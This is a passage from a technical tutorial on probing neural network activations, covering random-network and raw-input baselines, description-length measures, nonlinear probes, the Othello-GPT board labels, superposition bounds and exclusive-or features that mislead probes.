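Carry probes have a similar problem when one probe covers several columns. In binary addition, carries become more common from right to left, so a probe that detected only the column would reach an AUROC of 0.59 on equal numbers of examples from the three rightmost columns. Shuffling the carry labels within each column would show how much of a probe's score comes from detecting the column.

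### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the network's architecture but replaces its trained weights with random ones. If a probe does equally well on the random network, the original network's training isn't needed to explain the probe's success.

Random layers keep much of their input. Multiplying the input by a random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs almost never maps different inputs to the same output, so a carry that was linearly separable stays linearly separable. Non-linear units discard part of the input, but in a wide layer different units discard different parts. In a transformer, each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream still includes the token's embedding after the random blocks have added their outputs.

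A random layer can even make a variable easier to read. A linear probe on a full adder's three input bits can predict the sum bit correctly for at most six of the eight possible inputs, or 75%. If the inputs first pass through a few dozen random ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, the eight resulting activation vectors will almost certainly be in general position, and a hyperplane can then separate the sum bit perfectly. A researcher who compared a trained layer only with the raw input would therefore credit training with a gain that a random non-linear layer can also produce.

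Older language studies found small gaps between trained and random layers. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The gap was larger for finding the word on which another word grammatically depends, where the probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network, 84.5% on ELMo's second layer and 89.7% on its first.

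Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. Probes for part of speech were 91.3% accurate on the embeddings alone, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. A random layer mixes in information from neighbouring words, which helps to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb.

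In all these experiments, the random network kept its trained embeddings. Li and colleagues reset everything in GPT-2, including the embeddings, and the logistic regression probe's score fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. Unlike random embeddings, trained ones place words with similar grammar near each other, so without them the probe had to learn each word separately. This also explains why it scored about the same on the real tags (38.8%) as on the control tags (35.8%). Keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers add, whereas resetting them tests what training adds as a whole. Anyone reporting an untrained baseline should state which of the two they used.

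A transformer with random inner layers can still compute something of interest if its embeddings are trained. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) froze the random inner layers of a transformer and trained only the layers at its ends. Training just the output layer, which amounts to a linear readout of a random network, gave 27.3% on decimal addition. Training just the embeddings and leaving every other layer random gave 100%, presumably because training can find embeddings that let the random layers compute something useful.

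One set of random weights may also be unrepresentative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on a trained model with probes on 100 random versions and focuses on the gain over the random versions. Comparing with guessing instead would not separate what the network computes from what was already in the input. In the paper's experiment on spatial information, with the embeddings held fixed, the early trained layers were only slightly better than the random ones, but by the final layers the Z-score was about 25. A Z-score measures the gap in units of the spread among random networks. If that spread is tiny, even a small gain in accuracy gives a large Z-score, so the gain itself is worth reporting too.

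*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) took a method for finding meaningful features in a model's raw units and ran it on random versions of three language models. The average scores were 0.60–0.68 for the random models and 0.76–0.84 for the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. In two of the three random models, none of the 175 features tested reached the threshold of 0.75, but 11 did in the third. The paper used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much that number would vary across seeds.

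How well a probe can read the carry from an untrained network depends on how the network combines its tokens. Suppose each digit is one token. An untrained attention layer weights all tokens roughly equally, so its output is close to their average. The sums 19 + 82 and 91 + 28 contain the same digits in different places, so their token and position embeddings have the same average, but only the first sum carries out of the units column. Once a non-linear block has mixed each digit with its position, the averages for the two sums can differ. The carry may therefore be more readable in deeper layers of an untrained network than in its first attention layer, so the researcher should run the baseline at every layer.

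### The raw input

The simplest baseline leaves out the network and trains the same kind of probe on its input. If this probe scores well, the label can be read without any processing by the network. A linear probe on the digits already predicts the carry perfectly, so no layer can beat this baseline. The comparison is more useful for the sum bit, where the probe on the input scores only 75%.

In a language model, "the input" can mean the whole prompt or the embedding of the token being probed. The whole prompt determines the carry, but the equals sign at the end has the same embedding for every sum. A probe on that embedding can only give the more common answer, which is right 55% of the time for the units column. If a probe on a later layer at the same token reaches 97%, the network must have moved information about the digits to that token, though it may not have added them.

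Simpler input baselines test one cue at a time. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. It also compared them with random directions drawn to match the trained probe's statistics. A random direction is easy to beat because it isn't fitted to the labels, and beating it doesn't show whether the probe relies on surface confounds.

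Part-of-speech tagging shows how strong an input baseline can be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on fastText reduced this to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23, so BERT added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested.

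### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues question whether probing for information makes sense. They start from the data processing inequality, which implies that no layer can add information about a label beyond what the input contains. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the layer loses no information either, so it contains exactly as much as the input. In random sums, for example, the carry out of the units column has 0.993 bits of uncertainty. Any layer that keeps the units digits distinguishable contains all 0.993 bits of information about the carry, even if the layer is untrained or just copies the input. A perfect probe would give every such layer the same score, so the score would depend on the addition task and not on what the network had learned.

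They also conclude that researchers who want to estimate information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a weaker one only underestimates it. They argue that selectivity is a poor criterion for choosing probes, since the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label it stored in training. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, though knowing a language involves memorizing many words.

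A layer can lose information, as the full adder's hidden layer does. But for many layers it is reasonable to assume that nothing is lost, and the conclusion about information then follows.

Probes can still be useful, because the later layers of a network are not perfect probes themselves. Each unit in those layers starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can use a carry that a weighted sum can extract more directly than one scattered across the digits' joint pattern. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a layer can make information easier to extract, and they recommend that future work define this more rigorously. Their results show why this matters. In six languages, BERT appeared to contain slightly less information than fastText, or the same amount, although in principle the word can be recovered from BERT's activation. They explain that their probes couldn't learn to extract everything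 from a limited training set.

Whether memorization matters also depends on the question. It makes no difference when estimating information, but it matters a great deal when testing whether a layer groups together sums that involve a carry, because a probe that has memorized 100 pairs of digits would succeed even if the layer didn't group them. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed keeping the labels and replacing the activations with a less informative input, such as the word by itself. In reply, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends control tasks on different grounds. It argues that, as long as the control is random, changing the labels is equivalent to changing the activations, both in theory and in its experiments.

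### Description length

Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for that label. The label takes almost no bits if p is close to 1, 1 bit if p is 0.5, and 6.6 bits if p is 0.01.

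Bob doesn't have a trained probe at first, so the message has to cover the cost of learning one. The online code does this in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at 1 bit per yes-or-no label.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until she has sent every label.

With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length is

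L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all later examples and p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before that example.

Suppose 800 sums are sent in blocks of 20, 180 and 600. Layer A has a unit that equals the carry, and layer B only copies the digits. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and each applies to every label in its block.

| Block | Layer A: probability of the correct label | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability of the correct label | Layer B: bits |
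|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Next 180 | 0.90 | 27 | 0.70 | 93 |
| Last 600 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 56 | | 157 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. The probes on both layers end up nearly perfect, but layer B needs almost three times as many bits because its probe takes longer to learn. Description length can therefore distinguish a layer from the raw digits even when a probe can reach 100% accuracy on either.

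Code length also reflects how much a probe has to memorize. In the control task for the carry, a separate coin toss sets the label for each of the 100 pairs, and neither the activations nor the rule for carrying can reveal the results. If all 100 pairs occur, any code therefore needs at least 100 bits on average to send the control labels, even at a layer where a probe eventually gets every label right.

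Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a multilayer probe and measured both accuracy and code length, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real tags: accuracy | Control: accuracy | Real tags: code length | Control: code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags took far more bits. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy at that layer ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while code length never did. Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On part of speech, the probe was only 2.1 points more accurate with the first trained layer than with the random one, but encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with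 the trained layer and 294,000 with the random one.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which encodes the probe's weights explicitly, using more bits for weights that need more precision. Its results mostly agreed with the online code's, except on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits, against 56,800 for the trained one), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55,000 bits, against 65,000 for the random one). A small difference under one code is therefore weak evidence.

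The code length depends on the kind of probe, its penalty, the scale of the units and the sizes of the blocks, so it is not a property of the layer alone. A researcher should keep all of these the same when comparing layers, and average over several random orders of the data, because the early blocks are small. For the carry, if the first few blocks contain most of the 100 digit pairs, a probe that merely memorizes them will encode the later labels in few bits. If every block introduces new pairs, a probe that has learned the rule will produce a shorter code than one that has memorized pairs.

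## When no hyperplane separates the classes

A failed linear probe needs as much checking as a successful one. If a probe for the carry scores near chance on new addition problems, the layer may not contain the carry. It may instead encode the carry in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover, or the network may store the carry at another token. The researcher may also have chosen a label that doesn't match how the network sorts its inputs.

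The fitting method can also lower a probe's accuracy. For the full adder's sum bit, the best plane classifies 75% of the raw inputs correctly, but logistic regression on the same eight inputs classifies only 50% correctly. The odd and even corners of the cube have the same average, (½, ½, ½), so, as noted earlier, the weights that minimize its loss are all zero.

Some checks take little work. If two inputs with different labels produce the same activation, as at the token 47 in the earlier example, no probe of any kind can tell them apart, and the researcher should look at a later token. If the network reliably writes the correct tens digit, which depends on the carry from the units column, its activations must contain information about that carry somewhere.

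### Three nonlinear probes

The usual next step is a multilayer probe with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is a weighted sum of those units. On the full adder's raw inputs, where s = a + b + c, three hidden units are enough to read the sum bit:

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

This equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 when s is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The layer in this example holds only a, b and c, so the probe itself did the addition. A nonlinear probe's success shows that the information is present, which we already knew for a layer that copies its input.

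A kernel classifier compares a new activation x with each training activation xᵢ. Its score is

Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b,

where K measures similarity and the fit chooses the weights αᵢ. With K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)², this is equivalent to a linear probe on the units together with all their squares and pairwise products. Its boundary can be an ellipsoid or a pair of parallel planes, but it still can't read the sum bit from a, b and c. Any quadratic score has the same total over the odd corners as over the even ones, so the argument that ruled out a plane applies again. A Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), allows a boundary of almost any shape. The researcher has to tune σ, because a small value makes the probe depend only on the closest training activations and a large one makes the boundary nearly flat.

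A nearest-neighbour probe gives each new activation the majority label among the k closest training activations. It assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary, but units unrelated to the label can dominate the distances it relies on. Suppose one standardized unit of a 128-unit layer encodes the carry and the other 127 vary independently. With 10,000 training sums, a new activation's nearest neighbour has the same carry label only about two-thirds of the time, although a linear probe would be almost perfect. Increasing k makes the nearest-neighbour probe more accurate.

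A nearest-neighbour classifier can even score below chance. Suppose a layer represents the units digits of two numbers as plain numbers, and the label is whether their sum is odd. If the researcher holds out the pair (7, 5), its closest neighbours are (6, 5), (8, 5), (7, 4) and (7, 6), all of which have the opposite label.

The table shows how much each probe can memorize on a 128-unit layer, assuming that the activations are distinct and in general position.

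| Probe | Fitted numbers | Largest sample it can fit under any labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 129 | 129 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 1,301 | roughly 1,000 |
| Quadratic kernel | 8,385 | 8,385 |
| Gaussian kernel | one per training example | any size |
| Single nearest neighbour | none, but it stores every example | any size |

By Cover's formula, a probe with the quadratic kernel has an even chance of separating 16,770 randomly labeled points. With a good penalty, a probe can generalize from fewer examples, but its accuracy on the training data is uninformative until the sample is much larger than 16,770. As before, sample size means the number of distinct cases. All the nonlinear probes in the table could memorize the 100 pairs of units digits, so the test set needs pairs that were held out of training. Another option is to reduce the activations to a few principal components first.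 With eight components, a quadratic probe has only 45 parameters to fit.

### The linear separability gap

A multilayer probe is often slightly more accurate than a linear one, and the researcher has to decide whether the improvement comes from the layer or from the probe. Both probes should use the same training and test examples, and the penalty should be tuned separately for each. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that one probe was better fitted. Running both on a control task shows how much of the improvement could come from memorizing.

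Li and Subramani combine these comparisons into the linear separability gap, which is the nonlinear probe's selectivity minus the linear probe's. Their nonlinear probe had 64 hidden units. Across 25 models and six languages, the gap was negative on average for both a word's inflection and its lexeme. It was consistently negative for the lexeme, even though the nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate at most depths. It varied much more for inflection and was sometimes near zero. Li and Subramani conclude that the nonlinear probe's extra capacity tends to capture spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure.

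The gap can't support quite that much. Rearranging the definition gives

gap = (improvement on the real task) − (improvement on the control task),

where each improvement is the nonlinear probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's. If the linear probe is already close to 100% on the real task, as it was for inflection in most languages, the nonlinear probe has almost no room to improve there and plenty of room on the control. The gap is then negative whatever the layer encodes. It can also be negative when a variable really is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose accuracy rises from 75% to 100% on the real task and from 60% to 100% on the control. The gap is −15 points, yet only the nonlinear probe reads the variable properly. Li and Subramani's linear probe was also a ridge regression, which minimizes squared error, so the two probes differed in more than the shape of their boundaries.

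It is more informative to report all four accuracies, and to repeat the comparison on held-out types that neither probe could have memorized.

### A feature stored as a distance

A puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, shows how to find out what a nonlinear encoding looks like. The puzzle supplies a small network that detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food. The network gets each property right more than 95% of the time, so its hidden layers must contain information about all eight. At one 64-unit layer, linear probes read seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, a linear probe scored 0.487 and a small multilayer probe scored 0.987.

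The solver first checked whether "country" was a combination of two other labels. If it were the exclusive-or of "food" and "person", for instance, a layer could encode those two linearly and later layers could combine them. The solver tested AND, OR and exclusive-or for each of 21 pairs, and none of these 63 combinations matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time.

The next candidates were simple shapes. Assigning each activation to the class with the closer average was right 49.5% of the time, so the two classes had no separate centres. Activation length alone did better, with an AUROC of 0.79, and texts that mentioned a country had shorter activations. This suggested that the encoding depended on distance, but more in some directions than in others.

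A quadratic probe on the first eight principal components reached 0.973. The quadratic part of its score has the form xᵀAx, and the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix A are the axes along which the boundary curves. One eigenvalue was more than three times the size of any other, so most of the curvature lay along one axis. That axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction of the linear probe for food. The activation's squared projection onto the food direction predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

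The layer therefore holds two properties on one axis. The sign of the projection shows whether the text mentions food, and a projection close to zero means that the text mentions a country. The two labels were statistically independent in the data, so this wasn't a side effect of texts that mention both. The full adder's s works the same way. The carry is 1 when s is above 1.5, and the three input bits are not all equal when s is close to 1.5.

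Later layers can read such an encoding easily. Suppose the projection p is near ±1 for texts that mention a country and near ±3 for the rest. Then ReLU(p − 2) + ReLU(−p − 2) is 0 for the first group and about 1 for the second, so two units in the next layer are enough to make the classes linearly separable.

A network can also be deliberately trained to encode a variable this way. The solver trained another version of the network alongside a linear classifier for "country" and rewarded the network for making that classifier fail. The linear AUROC ended at 0.519 and the multilayer probe's at 0.974, while the network's accuracy on every property stayed at about 95% or higher. The activations for texts that mentioned a country had split into two clumps, with the activations for other texts in between.

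### The Othello board under two labellings

The best-known failure of a linear probe, on the Othello network mentioned earlier, was caused by the label. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games to predict legal moves. It received only the list of moves, not the board, but its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

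Li and colleagues then probed each layer for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4–23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, while a multilayer probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the multilayer probe's error was 25.4–26.4%, only slightly lower than the linear probe's 26.7–28.9%. The random network's activations preserved some of the moves, but the multilayer probe could not recover the board from them. Its accuracy on the trained network must therefore have depended on something that training had produced. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

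About 53% of squares are occupied, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. The linear probes had about the same error rate on the random network. Even on the trained network, they learned little about the colour of the discs beyond which squares were occupied.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The table gives the error at the best layer in each paper.

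| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Multilayer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the multilayer probe had done with the old ones. (Nanda and colleagues' baseline for a random network is hard to interpret, since its accuracy of 34–37% is lower than a constant answer of "empty" would get.)

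Colour, as noted earlier, is the exclusive-or of "mine" (m) and "black to move" (t), written m ⊕ t.

| m (mine) | t (black to move) | Colour of the disc | m ⊕ t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Black | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | White | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | White | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Black | 0 |

If a layer encodes m and t as two separate directions, the four cases form the corners of a square, with the black discs at two opposite corners and the white discs at the other two. If the four cases are equally common, both colours have the same average, and logistic regression learns nothing. A linear probe would succeed if the layer also encoded the exclusive-or of m and t along a third direction. The multilayer probe needs only two hidden units to separate the colours, because ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(1 − m − t) is 1 for black and 0 for white. Nanda suggests in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*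 that the original nonlinear probe had learned this exclusive-or.

The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task better because swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. A network that uses these labels needs only one set of rules for both players.

Nanda found the new labels by looking at single units. One unit seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. He then trained linear probes for black and white separately on odd and even moves. Each probe was nearly perfect on the kind of move it was trained on, and the odd-move and even-move directions were almost exact opposites.

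Splitting the data in this way is a good general test for a hidden exclusive-or. In column addition, for example, a column's result digit is odd when either the sum of the column's digits is odd or a 1 carries in, but not both. If a layer encodes those two facts linearly and a probe for "the result digit is odd" fails, the researcher can fit one probe on sums with a carry-in and another on sums without. Both probes should succeed, with opposite directions. Knowing which variable to split by is the hard part, but the puzzle solver's check of label combinations can help. It found nothing for "country", but it would have found a perfect match for "white" if the list of labels had included "mine" and "black to move".

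Editing the network's activations also supported the new labels. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Edits that changed a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, which used several steps of gradient descent on the nonlinear probe, gave an average of 0.12.

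Later work also describes the board encoding as linear. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even in a single-layer Othello network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating a linear encoding of the board, then using it to predict legal moves. This account must be incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the correct moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the full board.

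The case doesn't show that whenever a linear probe fails, the network encodes something else linearly. Whether an encoding counts as nonlinear always depends on the choice of label. Nanda and colleagues ask how to describe a unit that holds the square of a distance. The encoding is nonlinear for a researcher who probes for the distance, but gravity depends on the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural variable for a network that computes gravitational forces.

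### Linear encoding and linear recovery

A linear probe can also fail when the label is right and the encoding is linear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, multiplied by the features' values:

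activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

They are linearly accessible if, for each feature, some weighted sum of the units recovers its value to within a small error ε.

A full adder shows the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. The sum of its three input bits, s, equals 2 × carry-out + sum bit, so a single unit that holds s represents both output bits linearly. A linear probe can read the carry from that unit with a threshold at 1.5, but it can't read the sum bit, which alternates between 0 and 1 as s rises from 0 to 3.

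In language models the concern is a layer that represents many more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. This can work if only a few features are active on any one input. A probe with direction bᵢ for feature i then gives the score

zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other active features j.

The second term is interference. If up to k features can be active and their interference might all have the same sign, each bᵢ·aⱼ has to be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products around 1/√d, so d has to grow with k².

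Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough for m features, and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to constants that depend on ε. To prove the lower bound, they show that with too few dimensions, some probe must receive substantial interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the score in the same direction, so an input that activates those k pushes the error above ε. The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features that a probe only has to classify. Nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions, about k log(m/k).

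In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that for a million features with 100 active at a time, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs 20,000. They note that a typical hidden size of 4,096 lies in between. These figures assume the unknown constants are 1. In their simulations, nonlinear recovery started to work at about twice the formula's value, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here and still below 4,096.

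Linear probes can still work in a layer of 4,096 units. The bounds are for guaranteed recovery on every possible combination of 100 features, including the worst, but on a typical input much of the interference cancels. If the directions are random, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or 0.16, while the feature itself adds 1 to the score. A threshold at 0.5 is then wrong on about 0.07% of typical inputs. A probe can therefore be 99.9% accurate even in a layer where linear recovery is impossible in Garg and colleagues' sense. The errors matter more when the feature is rare. If it is active on one input in 10,000, false alarms outnumber correct detections by about seven to one.

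The remedy that Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose is sparse coding. For each activation y, it searches for a short list of features that reproduces it, by minimizing

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|,

where the columns of W are the features' directions and h holds their values. The second term pushes most of the values to zero. In simulations with up to 500 features, sparse coding was 92% accurate on combinations of features that the training data lacked, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With the true directions supplied, its accuracy was about 97% at every size tested, up to 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions, it fell behind the linear probe at the larger sizes.

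On real activations, sparse coding had almost no advantage over a linear probe. Across eight text-classification datasets, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and a linear probe on the raw activations averaged 95.6%. Those datasets don't hold out any combinations of concepts, so the comparison didn't test whether the linear probes would fail on new combinations.

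## Testing the probe under conditions it was not trained on

A random split puts the same combinations of variables in the training and test sets, so a good test score doesn't show how well the probe will work on a combination missing from both. In January 2024 the AI researcher Sam Marks wrote that the exclusive-or of two unrelated features is often linearly readable from a language model's activations, and that a probe can fail on new combinations because it has picked up this exclusive-or instead of the feature itself.

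### Readable exclusive-ors

As in the Othello example, a linear probe can reliably read the exclusive-or of two binary variables only if the layer encodes it along an additional direction. Otherwise, the probe's accuracy is at most 75% when the four combinations of their values are equally common.

Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", some true and some false, and 1,500 negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, at the final full stop in layer 14, fitted logistic regressions on 80% of the statements, and tested them on the other 20%. A probe for whether the text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was perfect or nearly so, although a language model has no obvious use for that fact. The result was the same for random text followed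 by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

The effect doesn't always appear. Another researcher tested a different model on product reviews and got over 90% accuracy for the speaker and for the sentiment, but no more than 75% for their exclusive-or. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, accuracy for the exclusive-or passed 75% only in the last layer, at one point in training.

By a theorem of Jürgen Forster, a layer needs at least 2^(N/2) − 1 units for linear probes to perfectly separate every exclusive-or of N features, including exclusive-ors of three or more features. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 units in its residual stream, so this is possible for at most 24 features.

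### Useful computation or by-product

To check whether exclusive-ors become readable by chance in any large network, Marks first shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment. Probes could still read the speaker and the word "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 75%. As noted earlier, a few dozen random ReLU units are enough to separate the full adder's sum bit, but that example has only eight inputs and no other variation.

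The model may compute exclusive-ors because some of them are useful. To classify a negated statement as true or false, for example, it has to combine "not" with whether the city and the country belong together. Early layers might compute many such combinations before the network has determined which ones it needs. This would explain an exclusive-or involving "not" better than one involving "banana", which has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

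They may also be a by-product of other computation. Marks leaned towards a version in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with a combination of the two, and the probe adds them up. Another version is interference: the network writes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, perhaps because the same attention heads have to carry both. To see why that is enough, code the features a and b as +1 or −1. Their product ab is then +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so it is the exclusive-or up to a change of sign. Suppose the network writes a along v + δ when b = +1 and along v − δ when b = −1. The activation is

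a(v + bδ) = av + abδ,

so any systematic difference in how the network writes a is also a direction for the exclusive-or.

Interference should produce weak exclusive-ors. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. This doesn't show that interference produced the exclusive-or, because a network would probably also represent a combination weakly if it rarely used that combination.

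Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, shows how a by-product of this kind can arise. He trained a small network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU units. Its task was to output, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. Each unit ended up with only two input weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, scattered over the inputs. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four classes. Write A for the output of units with the positive weight on both, B₁ for those with it on v₁ only, B₂ for those with it on v₂ only, and C for those with it on neither. Ignoring the other inputs, the readouts are

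v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B₁ − 4B₂ − (8/3)C

v₁ ⊕ v₂ = (20/3)B₁ + (20/3)B₂ − (40/3)C.

(The paper prints the first formula with B₁ and B₂ swapped.) A probe can read the exclusive-or even though the training task did not require it. But its weight vector has a length of 16.3, against 6.8 for v₁, so an L2 penalty on it is nearly six times as large. Newgas concludes that a regularized probe will usually learn the plain feature instead, although an L1 penalty can sometimes reverse this.

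The exclusive-or still has some effect on the probe. If we treat each class as one unit and fit the maximum-margin probe for v₁ only on inputs where v₂ is off, the probe still classifies both values of v₁ correctly when v₂ is on. However, the gap between their scores shrinks to 70% of what it was when v₂ was off.

### What the exclusive-or does to a probe

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the layer encodes the exclusive-or. Suppose one unit holds a and another holds the exclusive-or at r times the strength:

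x = (a, r·ab).

The researcher wants a probe for a but collects training data only where b = +1. There the activation is a(1, r), so both units reveal a perfectly. The separating probe with the smallest weights uses both, and points along (1, r). Its score in training is a(1 + r²). Where b = −1 the activation is a(1, −r) and the score is a(1 − r²). The margin therefore falls to

(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

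of its former value, which is 60% at r = 0.5 and nothing at r = 1.

With noise, a smaller margin means more errors. The table assumes independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each unit.

| r | Margin that remains | Accuracy where b = +1 | Accuracy where b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 99.5% | 71.3% |
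| 1 | 0% | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.2 | −18% | 99.9% | 28.7% |

A stronger exclusive-or makes the probe score higher on new examples from the training condition but lower under all other conditions. Checking which variables correlate with the label can reveal ordinary confounds, but it misses b, which is constant in the training data and so correlates with nothing. The exclusive-or, ab, does correlate with the label.

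Training on both values of b solves the problem in this example. The second unit then no longer predicts a, so the probe points along (1, 0) and scores 97.7% in both conditions. For the same reason, matched designs should vary features such as the wording and the length of the numbers from one pair to the next, while keeping them the same within each pair. Researchers can only vary the features they have thought of, so they also need to test the probe in conditions it wasn't trained on.

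### The cross-condition test

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic way to test a probe on conditions it was not trained on, using recordings from monkeys' brains. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct response depended on which of two contexts was active, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. The four images and two contexts made eight conditions.

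Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, one of which is by context. For each division, the test trains a linear classifier on three conditions from each group and scores it on the two left out. The cross-condition score is the average over all 16 ways to choose those two. Ordinary cross-validation instead includes all eight conditions in both the training and test data.

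Ordinary accuracy and the cross-condition score can differ a lot. In the second after an image appeared, a classifier decoded the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but the cross-condition score was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90% and the cross-condition score was about 80%.

Bernardi and colleagues also report that the cross-condition score for context was significantly lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, while the drop in ordinary accuracy was not significant. This is weak evidence that the cross-condition score tracks behaviour better, because the drops in the two prefrontal areas were of similar size (about 0.07 for the cross-condition score and 0.05–0.06 for ordinary accuracy) and the uncertainty on the drop in ordinary accuracy was about three times as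 large.

With so few conditions, a random arrangement can score well above 50% by luck. Bernardi and colleagues therefore estimate how much scores vary around chance by moving each condition's cloud of activations to a random position, while keeping the variance between conditions and the general shape of the clouds. They don't use the other 34 divisions as the comparison, because these overlap with the one being tested.

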